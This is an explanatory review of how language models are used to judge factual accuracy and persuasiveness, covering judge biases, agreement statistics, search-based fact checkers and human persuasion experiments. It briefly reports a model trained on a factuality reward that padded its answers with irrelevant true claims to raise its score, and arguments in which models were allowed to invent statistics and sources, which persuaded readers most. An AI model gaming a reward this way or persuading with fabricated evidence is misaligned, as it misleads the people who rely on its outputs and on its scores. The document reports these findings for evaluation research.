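# Language models as judges of factual accuracy and persuasiveness, and the human benchmarks that persuasion needs

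## What an LLM judge does, and what it means to measure persuasion

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text, or to choose the better of two, in place of a human evaluator. Developers use such judges because their systems produce far more text than people can read, and because an open-ended answer rarely has one correct wording that a simple program could look for. They would like to use judges to grade factuality, the degree to which evidence supports the checkable statements in a text, and persuasiveness, the power of a text to change what its readers think. Judges do fairly well at factuality and much less well at persuasiveness. Much of the gap exists because the correct verdict on factuality depends on the evidence, while the correct verdict on persuasiveness depends on how much readers change their minds.

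### How a judge works

The developer writes a prompt that contains the text to be judged, instructions on what to look for, and usually the question or task the text responds to. The instructions may be a single line or a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes each level of the scale. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, gave two small judges a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, relevance, clarity and writing constraints, and described each fifth of a scale from 0 to 100. The model replies in a fixed format, often after a short explanation, and an ordinary program extracts the number or letter.

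An LLM judge can score one text at a time (single-answer grading) or compare two texts and either name the better one or declare a tie (pairwise comparison). Either form can be reference-guided, meaning the prompt also contains a correct answer. Pairwise comparison picks up small differences, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems: ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but its scores are less stable. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that changing only the numerical scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on a seven-point range, although most design changes had much smaller effects.

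None of this shows that the verdicts are right. Checking that requires comparing them with human labels for a sample of the same texts. Asking the judge again is not enough, because any judge can be consistently wrong. One of Tiwari's judges, LLaMA-3-8B, scored 300 answers three times each and gave 97.3% of them the same score every time. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 (where 1 is perfect) with the average of nine human raters, who agreed with one another almost completely. LLaMA-3-8B is a small and dated model, and its figures do not carry over to current ones.

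Many researchers use LLM judges without checking them against people. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. LLM judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation, which appeared in 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against people.

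### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Using LLMs as judges became an accepted practice largely because of *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Others had already tried GPT-4 as an evaluator, but this was the first systematic study of the method. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing and roleplay to maths and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answer was better. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. It gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month, and the team used a random sample of 3,000.

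On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and a human rater picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two human raters did so 81% of the time. The 85% figure prompted much later work, though GPT-4 is now several generations old. It counts only the votes in which both sides named a winner, which were 859 out of 1,343 for the first turn. When ties were included, and verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers were counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time.

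The comparison with people also slightly favors the judge, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. Agreement also depended on which models were compared, rising from 70% when the two were close in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. The votes measured overall preference, and Zheng and colleagues concede that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single measure. The 85% therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4 was good at identifying answers that were true, well written or likely to convince a doubter.

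### Position bias and length bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of nearly equal quality, and showed every pair to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 returned the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. When the verdict flipped, the answer shown first usually benefited. Consistency was 86% on maths questions but only 42% on writing, so position bias may be a particular problem when grading persuasive prose. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice.

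Position bias has shrunk in the best models but has not disappeared. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measured how far the first slot's win rate was from one half. The gap was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The bias can also favor the second slot. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on pairs of summaries. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. Swapping the order can also reduce accuracy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that swapping cut the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points on question pairs designed to mislead a judge.

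Length bias, which Zheng and colleagues call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and pasted the rephrased items in front of the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%. In the later *Judging the Judges*, three judges still favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter ones. Some judges also score their own output too highly, which is called self-preference.

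### A fact and an effect

Swapping and length checks remove some noise from a verdict. They do not establish the correct verdict, which has to be determined differently for factuality than for persuasiveness.

The evidence for or against a factual claim doesn't depend on the reader. If a text gives the year a bridge opened, the records are the same whoever reads the text, and a developer can give them to the judge, which helps a great deal. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, when grading maths answers, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately first and then put that solution in the prompt, failures dropped to 3 of 20. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten recent models 600 difficult questions, each with a candidate answer and the verified one, and the judges' verdicts were right 96.5% of the time on average. That average is somewhat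 inflated, because where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, their majority verdict became the label. Some factual claims are hard to settle because evidence is missing or conflicting, but people can look for more.

Persuasion has no such record, and *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) states that "there is no gold standard for persuasiveness". The paper defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. Whether the effort succeeds depends on the other party. The same speech for rent control may win over undecided tenants, leave committed supporters' views unchanged and strengthen landlords' opposition. A judge that sees only the text therefore lacks part of what determines how persuasive it is.

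Researchers have measured two different things as "persuasion". Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive someone says a text is, whether or not it changed anyone's mind. Attitude change, also called actual persuasiveness, is the shift in a person's own stated view that a text or conversation causes. Human raters score texts, while human participants have their own attitudes measured in an experiment.

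Suppose a city prints a leaflet arguing that schools should start an hour later. A hundred human raters give it 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness because the prose is clear and the sleep statistics look solid. Researchers then give the leaflet to a random half of a thousand participants and ask all thousand how strongly they support a later start, from 0 to 100. Both halves average 61. Perceived persuasiveness is high, but attitude change is zero. This can happen even with careful raters, if some already wanted a later start and enjoyed seeing their case made well, and others assumed the leaflet would convince somebody else.

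An LLM judge asked to score the leaflet is guessing how it affects other people, just as the human raters are. Close agreement with the raters shows only that the judge guesses as they do, and their guesses may be poor.

### Kappa, rank correlation and the randomised experiment

Raw percentages of agreement mislead because two evaluators who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

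κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. With two possible winners, random judges would agree half the time, so GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench becomes (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.70. With ties allowed, chance agreement is about 33%, and the 66% becomes roughly 0.49. These are rough conversions, because a proper kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each evaluator uses each label. If a judge and a person each mark 90% of claims as true, for example, they would agree on 82% by chance, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17 instead of 0.70.

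Kappa suits categories such as true and false. For graded scores, researchers often use rank correlation, which measures how closely two evaluators put the same items in the same order, whatever scores they give. The common version is Spearman's ρ. With n items and no tied ranks, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If people score four speeches 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a lenient judge scores them 9, 8, 7 and 6, the order is the same, so the rank correlation ρ is 1 even though every score differs. If the judge swaps the top two speeches, ρ falls to 0.8, and if it reverses the whole order, ρ is −1. Dementaviciute and colleagues used this measure to compare nine published automated tests of persuasion, which they adapted and ran on the same fifteen models. Among the eight tests with stable results, the average ρ between two tests was 0.25, and seven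 different models came first on at least one of the nine tests. The tasks ranged from honest argument to deception. Some models refused the manipulative tasks, which lowered the agreement by about a quarter.

Kappa and rank correlation compare one set of labels with another, so measuring attitude change takes a randomised experiment. Researchers randomly assign participants either to read the message or to a control condition, in which they read something unrelated or nothing. The treatment effect is the average outcome in the message group minus the average in the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike apart from random variation, so a difference larger than that variation must come from the message. The control group also accounts for changes that would have happened without the message. If support for later school starts rose from 58 before a leaflet to 61 after it, a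 before-and-after comparison would suggest that the leaflet raised support by three points. But if the control group also rose from 58 to 61, perhaps because of a news story that week, the leaflet had no effect.

Such experiments need many people, because opinions vary much more than a single message moves them. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment with 500 people in each group can estimate an effect only to within about 3 points either way, and one with 5,000 in each group to within about 1 point. This is one reason automated substitutes are attractive. *LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a review of 30 automated methods, describes studies with human participants as costly, slow and ethically constrained. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) reports that randomised controlled trials are very rare in language-technology research and sometimes give different results from the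 field's usual evaluations.

### Why a high average says little about one quality

An LLM judge can match people well on average and still be a poor judge of persuasiveness, because the average depends on which tasks went into it. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models on 20 datasets with human labels. On the datasets with categorical labels, GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28, with a spread of 0.32. Its kappa was 0.84 for judging which of two answers follows an instruction, but −0.24 on a set of safety judgements. For judging whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, it scored 0.72, close to the 0.74 that a single person reaches against the pooled human labels. On yes-or-no questions about one set of chatbot conversations, it scored 0.05, while a single person reaches 0.58. Adding more datasets like the summaries would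 have raised the average without making GPT-4o better at judging conversation.

Newer judges are similarly uneven. The 21 models in *Reliability without Validity* reached kappas of up to 0.875 on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, but none got above 0.511 on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences. Agreement on MT-Bench is limited partly because people often disagree with one another about which answer they prefer. Yang and colleagues found that judges tracked human scores for overall quality moderately well, but the typical correlation for fluency and for coherence was near or below 0.4.

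Engagingness is probably the closest to persuasiveness of the qualities Bavaresco and colleagues examined, because both concern a text's effect on a reader. Every model's engagingness scores had a low correlation with human scores. None of the study's 20 datasets records whether a text changed anyone's mind.

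## Checking facts with a model and a search engine

An LLM judge can grade the factuality of a long answer by breaking it into single claims and looking each one up. FActScore, a 2023 tool, did this for biographies, using Wikipedia as evidence. *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wei, Yang et al., 2024) extended the idea to any topic with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a Google DeepMind program that uses Google Search. SAFE is now mainly of historical interest, but most later checkers keep its main steps.

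### SAFE, step by step

Wei and colleagues built SAFE to grade answers to LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. One prompt asks what is known about the Antarctic Treaty. In an invented example, a model answers: "Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington in 1959. It bans military bases on the continent and took effect in 1963. Washington is also home to the World Bank."

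SAFE first has a language model split the answer into individual facts, six in this case. The model then rewrites each fact so it makes sense alone, because a search for "it took effect in 1963" would return nothing useful. Next it drops any fact that doesn't help answer the question. For each remaining fact, the model writes a search query, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and marks the fact as supported or not supported.

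| Fact after splitting | Self-contained version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty | No change | Supported |
| They signed it in Washington | Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington | Supported |
| They signed it in 1959 | Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 | Supported |
| It bans military bases on the continent | The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases in Antarctica | Supported |
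| It took effect in 1963 | The Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1963 | Not supported (the year was 1961) |
| Washington is home to the World Bank | No change | Dropped as irrelevant |

### The F1@K score

The answer now has four supported facts and one unsupported fact. Its precision is 4/5, or 0.80. Precision alone would be a poor score, though, because a model could get full marks by stating one safe fact and stopping. Wei and colleagues therefore combined it with a measure of how much the answer tells the reader. If S is the number of supported facts, N the number of unsupported facts, and K the number of supported facts a reader would like to have:

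P = S / (S + N)

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), so it stays close to the lower of the two. An answer with 40 supported and 10 unsupported facts has a precision of 0.80. If K is 64, its recall is 40/64, or 0.625, and its F1@K is about 0.70. Once an answer has K supported facts, more of them can't raise its recall.

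F1@K depends heavily on the choice of K. The Antarctic answer scores 0.12 if the reader wants 64 facts and 0.89 if the reader wants four. Wei and colleagues found that the ranking of models was fairly stable once K was large enough, but the scores still vary with K. K is commonly set to the median number of claims in the answers under test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding or removing models changed this median enough to move F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

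### SAFE against crowdworkers

Wei and colleagues tested SAFE on 16,011 biographical facts that crowdworkers had already labelled for FActScore. SAFE's labels matched the crowdworkers' for 72% of the facts. They then took a random sample of 100 disagreements and worked out which label was correct. SAFE was right in 76 of them, about four times as many as the crowdworkers. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowdworkers did.

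These figures put a ceiling on SAFE's accuracy. If every label that SAFE and the crowdworkers shared was correct, SAFE was right about 72% of the facts plus 76% of the other 28%:

0.72 + 0.76 × 0.28 ≈ 0.93

So SAFE was at most about 93% accurate, and less if it ever made the same mistake as the crowdworkers. The 100 sampled cases were all disagreements, so they don't show how often that happened. If 5% of the shared labels were wrong, SAFE's accuracy would be about 90%. The crowdworkers were at most about 77% accurate, by the same calculation that gives 93% for SAFE, so they are a weak standard to beat. In March 2024, Wei and colleagues described SAFE's results as "superhuman rating performance". In their later NeurIPS version, they claimed only that such systems can outperform crowdsourced annotators.

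OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a grader with web access. People agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, but it doesn't report how often. In both cases, people's mistakes partly explain why agreement was only in the seventies, so a better checker wouldn't necessarily agree with them more.

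### What splitting adds

Later checkers changed some of SAFE's steps. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and skips the relevance step because its developers thought that step discarded too many good claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster successors. VeriFastScore is a small model that extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass, and FaStFact saves searches by first letting the model settle the claims it is confident about. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single agent to group related claims and reuse evidence among them. OpenAI used a method closer to SAFE to check GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore prompts. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims, then looked them up in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure.

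All of these methods still work claim by claim, and there is direct evidence that this helps. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested factuality metrics by planting errors in correct answers. They used 100 questions with long answers, mostly from Wikipedia, and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to a version with most of its details wrong. In an answer about US Independence Day, the mildest corruption changed the date of the Declaration to August 5, 1776, the next changed it to August 5, 1781, and the worst had the colonies freeing themselves from Spanish rather than British rule.

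A good metric should give a lower score to each successive version. Gharsallah and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is −1 when scores always fall as errors increase. Judges that gave the whole answer a single score reached between −0.70 and −0.86, while programs that split the answer into claims and compared them with the correct answer reached about −0.95. Llama 3.3 70B reached −0.86 as a judge of whole answers and −0.94 when it only split the answers and a smaller model compared the claims, so a better model doesn't explain the gap. The claim-splitting scores were also easier to interpret. About 20% of the facts remained intact in the worst versions, and one program gave those versions an average score of about 0.2.

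The test is narrow because the planted errors were mostly swapped dates, names and quantities, and an answer can get all of those right and still mislead.

### What evidence adds

*SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measured how much searching helps a model judge short answers, which don't need to be split into separate claims. The judge writes a query, reads up to three results, summarises them, notes what is still missing and searches again. After three rounds it declares the answer true or false. Three graduate researchers, who could see the correct answers, labelled the same responses.

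The main comparison used GPT-4o-mini both to answer the questions and to judge the answers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, the judge's kappa with the researchers' majority verdict was:

- 0.38 with no search
- 0.65 with one plain search
- 0.74 with one full round of SAGE
- 0.91 with three rounds

On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the same steps raised kappa from 0.38 to 0.70. The 0.91 is the study's best result. When the same judge graded answers by GPT-3.5, its kappa was 0.80 on AmbigQA and 0.56 on HotpotQA. The models are old and cheap, which makes the gain from search more striking. A full check cost less than half a cent and took about 27 seconds.

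Without search, the judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers. Badshah and colleagues note that a model could answer a question correctly and still accept a wrong answer to it when acting as a judge.

When the task is to summarise an article, the evidence is the article rather than the web, and the judge has to decide whether the summary contradicts it or adds anything to it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FaithJudge for this task and tests it on FaithBench, which has 75 articles and ten summaries of each by different models, with human notes on the errors. The articles are hard cases, chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about their summaries. To check one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article and the human notes on them.

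With these notes, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries the judge catches and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. The best result without the notes, also from o3-mini, was 68.8%. FaithJudge missed 74 of 396 faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. Tamber and colleagues left borderline summaries out of these figures. The method's main limitation is that people must first annotate several summaries of the same article. It therefore suits a leaderboard with a fixed set of articles but not a newsroom.

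Factual accuracy is practical to grade because a long answer can be split into claims, and each claim can be checked against evidence outside the answer. If a checker gets one claim wrong, the mistake doesn't affect its other verdicts, and a person can correct it by opening the web page the checker used. The method works well enough that researchers have used it to score the accuracy of chatbots' claims in a large persuasion experiment.

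Persuasiveness can't be checked one claim at a time. A checker could look up every sleep statistic in the leaflet supporting later school starts and still not know whether the leaflet would change a parent's mind.

### How closely newer checkers match people

Several recent audits report agreement figures for newer checkers. Amatya and colleagues took 300 claims that VeriScore had checked against web results, and two of the team labelled them without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compared VeriScore with people on scientific claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three judges on claims from AI search tools, and *Peerify* (2026) tested automated labels for claims in peer reviews. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 models the easier task of comparing an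 answer with a correct reference answer.

| Audit | Material | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* | Scientific claims | 69%, kappa 0.27 |
| Amatya and colleagues | Claims in long answers | 84%, kappa 0.65 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Claims from AI search tools | 80% to 95% |
| *Peerify* | Claims in peer reviews | 90%, kappa 0.87 |
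| Han and colleagues | Answers with a reference supplied | Kappa up to about 0.81 |

The claims and human labels differ too much between rows to rank the checkers. In Amatya and colleagues' audit, the two annotators agreed with each other on only 78% of claims (kappa 0.50), less often than VeriScore agreed with their consensus.

A consensus is easier to match than a single annotator, though, because it leaves out individual mistakes. When people had a reference answer, they agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.80, and 27 of the 54 models in Han and colleagues' test matched that level. The low figure for scientific claims may even be too high, because the annotators there relied mainly on VeriScore's own search results, and shared evidence can inflate agreement.

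How often a judge agrees with an annotator can depend as much on the annotator and the sample as on the judge. In the audit of AI search tools, GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another, who labelled a different sample, on 94.1%. The judge's size matters too. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with an annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

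Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether a checker accepts or rejects too many claims. On claims where Amatya and colleagues' two annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It rejected too many claims, whereas judges without search tend to accept too many. A developer who reads "not supported" as "false" will overcount a model's errors.

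### Thin or wrong evidence

Many of those wrong rejections occur because VeriScore gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search finds nothing. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision fell by about twenty points for models that wrote long answers. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The ranking of the models also changed, even though their answers were the same.

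The choice of search engine matters even when the evidence is the whole web. SAGE's kappa on AmbigQA was 0.91 with the search service Serper, 0.85 with Brave and 0.70 with Tavily.

Models are especially likely to mistake obscure but genuine items for fabrications. *HALLMARK* (2026) asked three models to label citations as real or fabricated, and counted "uncertain" as fabricated. Their majority vote was correct for 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations, but for only 32.7% of 52 real papers that an earlier round of labelling had wrongly marked as fabricated. All three models tended to repeat the original mistake, so adding more judges would not have fixed it.

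Search can also return plenty of evidence that is wrong. SAGE cannot weigh a source's credibility, so if several pages repeat an outdated claim, the judge will probably accept it. A judge can also reach the wrong verdict from accurate evidence. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the human majority. The largest group, 32 cases, involved faulty reasoning from accurate evidence, and another 15 involved incomplete evidence. Some judges also override a document supplied to them when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

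### Ambiguous claims

Some claims have no clear verdict even when everyone has the same evidence. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience labeled claims from AI answers about politics. Their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two careful people can read the same speeches and disagree about whether enough states say this to count as "most", or about what counts as saying it openly. Wilde and colleagues found that most disagreements were, like this one, about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts.

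The AI judge, which could search the web, reached a macro F1 of 0.69 against the final expert labels. Macro F1 averages performance on true and false claims, giving each equal weight. The judge tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 of these cases and found that in 60% the judge was either correct or had spotted a real ambiguity. For example, it rejected a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

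Checkers can handle opinions about as well as facts. In *Peerify*, the automated labels matched people's on 90.5% of objective claims and 90.1% of subjective ones. Those labels recorded whether a claim had support, which is often a clear question even when the claim is an opinion. Wilde and colleagues' experts also agreed more about political neutrality (alpha 0.72) than about facts, and the AI judge's macro F1 for neutrality was 0.85. The experts had a detailed flowchart for deciding whether a response was neutral. Precise rules can make people and models consistent on a contested question, though someone who rejects the rules has no reason to accept the verdicts.

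### True claims that mislead

Claim-by-claim checking works worst on text that misleads by leaving out facts. Suppose a company's report describes its three profitable quarters and leaves out a fourth in which it lost more than it had earned in the other three. Every claim in the report is true, so its precision is 1. Recall doesn't reveal the omission either, because it depends on how many supported facts the report contains, not on which ones are missing.

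A developer who checked only facts would have missed how the models tested on NewsBench differed in balance. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four, with no false claims in 91.1% of its responses, but only 74.8% of its responses passed as neutral. Claude Opus 4.7 made no false claims in 58.9% of its responses, while 82.2% of its responses passed as neutral.

Models can also learn to exploit the gap during training. Amatya and colleagues studied a training method that rewards a model for supported claims and gives relevance little weight. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies the resulting model wrote, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Models trained with other methods also added irrelevant claims. Filtering out irrelevant claims cut precision by 4 to 15 points for every model that wrote long answers. SAFE's relevance step would catch some of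 this padding, but relevance filters also make mistakes. Only 55% of the claims that Amatya and colleagues' filter removed were actually irrelevant.

### Confident falsehoods and judges without search

A judge that can't look anything up can rely only on its training and the text it is given, which may be written to convince. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in neutral terms. A second copy argued for a false answer with as much confidence and emotion as it could. A third copy read both in random order, chose the one it judged correct and rated its confidence. One question, for example, was whether sharks can get cancer. The correct answer was that they can, and the false answer was "Absolutely not," supported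 by the claim that sharks have a unique immune system.

Agarwal and Khanna counted how often the judge chose the falsehood, and also weighted each choice by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = total confidence in wrong choices / total confidence in all choices

If a judge is wrong once in four questions, its plain override rate is 0.25. But if its confidence was 0.9 when it was wrong and 0.5 each time it was right, the weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or about 0.38. The weighted rate is more useful to a developer who plans to trust only confident verdicts.

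All five models, which ranged from 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. Most were least vulnerable when each side wrote about 90 to 120 words. Most also did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to trick a model. Phi-4, one of the largest of the five, remained fairly confident even when wrong.

The study doesn't prove that the rhetoric caused these errors, because only the false side argued forcefully and it had no comparison in which both sides wrote plainly. TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, so a small model may have chosen some because it learned them in training. The models are also far weaker than current ones.

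Still, the result fits what Badshah and colleagues found when their judges had no search. One model answered that Erica Campbell sang the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, and the judges without search accepted the answer. SAGE found sources naming Melonie Daniels and rejected the model's answer.

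## Anthropic's 2024 persuasion experiment and its failed automatic version

In April 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an experiment in which people stated their views before and after reading an argument. The researchers also tried using models in place of the human readers, but the models' scores matched the people's poorly.

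### The experiment with people

The researchers picked 28 topics on which they expected few people to hold firm opinions, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote a supporting and an opposing claim for each topic, 56 in all, including "emotional AI companions should be regulated". For each claim, three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus.

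Five Claude models (Claude Instant 1.2, Claude 1.3, Claude 2, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus) wrote arguments of the same length for the same claims. Each model received four prompts. One asked for an argument that would convince a doubter, one for an argument that mixed logic, emotion and credibility as an expert persuader would, and one for logical reasoning. The last let the model make up facts, statistics and sources. If each model answered each prompt once per claim, the models wrote 1,120 arguments, compared with 168 by people.

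The study had 3,832 participants. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and its persuasiveness score was the average shift from their first rating to their second. The score therefore measured attitude change rather than how persuasive readers thought the argument was.

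As a control, some participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their average shift was close to zero, which suggests that careless clicking didn't produce the other results. This control is weaker than a randomised one, because no group rated the same 56 claims twice without reading an argument. A participant might raise a rating on space ethics because the experiment seems to expect it, yet leave the rating for the freezing point of water unchanged. Anthropic concedes that some people may have reported larger shifts for this reason. That would inflate every average but matter less for comparisons between writers, since readers of every kind of argument faced the same pressure.

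### What it found

Most readers either kept their first rating or moved up by one point. Among both the small, fast models and the large ones, each new generation was more persuasive than the last. The human arguments were the most persuasive on average, but the difference between them and Claude 3 Opus's was not statistically significant.

The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Logical reasoning and evidence also worked better than emotional rhetoric. Anthropic suggests that people may not always check what they read. This result complicates using one judge for both factuality and persuasiveness. A judge that marks an argument down for its fake statistics would assess its factuality correctly but underestimate its effect on these readers.

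Claude 3 Opus is now many generations old, so its near-tie with human writers in early 2024 may not hold for newer models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled the studies that directly compared language models with humans and also found almost no difference on average (0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093). The studies varied a great deal, however, so the average could hide settings where models are much more persuasive than humans and others where they are less persuasive. Much larger experiments have since tested newer models in conversation.

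### The attempt to replace the readers

The automatic version followed the same steps, with models generating claims, adding arguments, and acting as the readers. Anthropic reports that the scores "did not correlate well with human judgments of persuasiveness". The post doesn't give the correlation, name the models that acted as readers, or specify whether the comparison was between single arguments or between the averages for each writer. The last omission matters because each argument had only three readers, while each writer's average was based on hundreds.

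Anthropic released the human data, and at least two teams have since tested models on it. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict which readers an argument had persuaded. They counted readers as persuaded if their rating rose by more than one point, and left out readers who had started at either end of the scale. GPT-4o correctly identified 98.4% of the persuaded readers, but only 32.6% of the readers it labelled as persuaded had been.

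These figures and GPT-4o's overall accuracy of 32.8% imply that it answered "persuaded" for about 99% of readers, when only about a third had moved that far. A program that always answered "not persuaded" would have been right about 67% of the time. The prompt was minimal, so a more careful one might do better. But a simple prompt worked well on another of the team's datasets, in which crowdworkers had picked the more convincing of two arguments, and GPT-4o matched the crowd's choice in 85.5% of pairs. Those labels, however, record perceived persuasiveness, not attitude change.

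In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) set a slightly different task, giving a model the claim, the argument and the reader's first rating, and asking it to predict the second. Predictions from OpenAI's o3 accounted for about 72% of the variation in second ratings. Most people's ratings barely change, though, so the first rating alone is a fairly good guide to the second. The comparison includes no program that uses only the first rating, so it's hard to tell how much o3 gained from the text.

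Neither analysis reports how closely a judge's scores track the average shift for each argument, which is the number missing from Anthropic's post.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest repeat of the automatic version with newer models. In the study, 391 people in the UK rated their views on three topics, including universal basic income and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, they read three Reddit comments, rated their view again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant, with that person's starting view, demographics and personality traits in the prompt. For all six models, the average rank correlation between the model's ranking and the matching person's was between −0.04 and 0.02, which means they were no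 better than chance at predicting which comments a person would find convincing.

Anthropic suggests three reasons why the automatic version failed: models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social reasoning that the task requires. Anthropic tests none of these in the post, but later work gives some evidence on each.

### Self-preference

If Claude overrates arguments written by Claude, its scores will diverge from those of human readers, who don't share this bias. The best evidence here comes from the 51 debates collected in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. Five professional annotators and four LLM judges assessed the transcripts. In the debates with a human player, the LLM judges named the model the winner 62% of the time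 on average, compared with 37% for the annotators.

Part of this gap comes from draws. The annotators called 24% of the debates a draw, while the judges called almost none. Among the debates with a winner, the annotators chose the model about 49% of the time, which makes the gap closer to 14 points than 25. The model also always played second, so position bias could explain some of the remaining gap. Because de Wynter and Yuan deliberately used different models as judges and debaters, any bias they found favors text that resembles the judge's own, rather than text the judge wrote.

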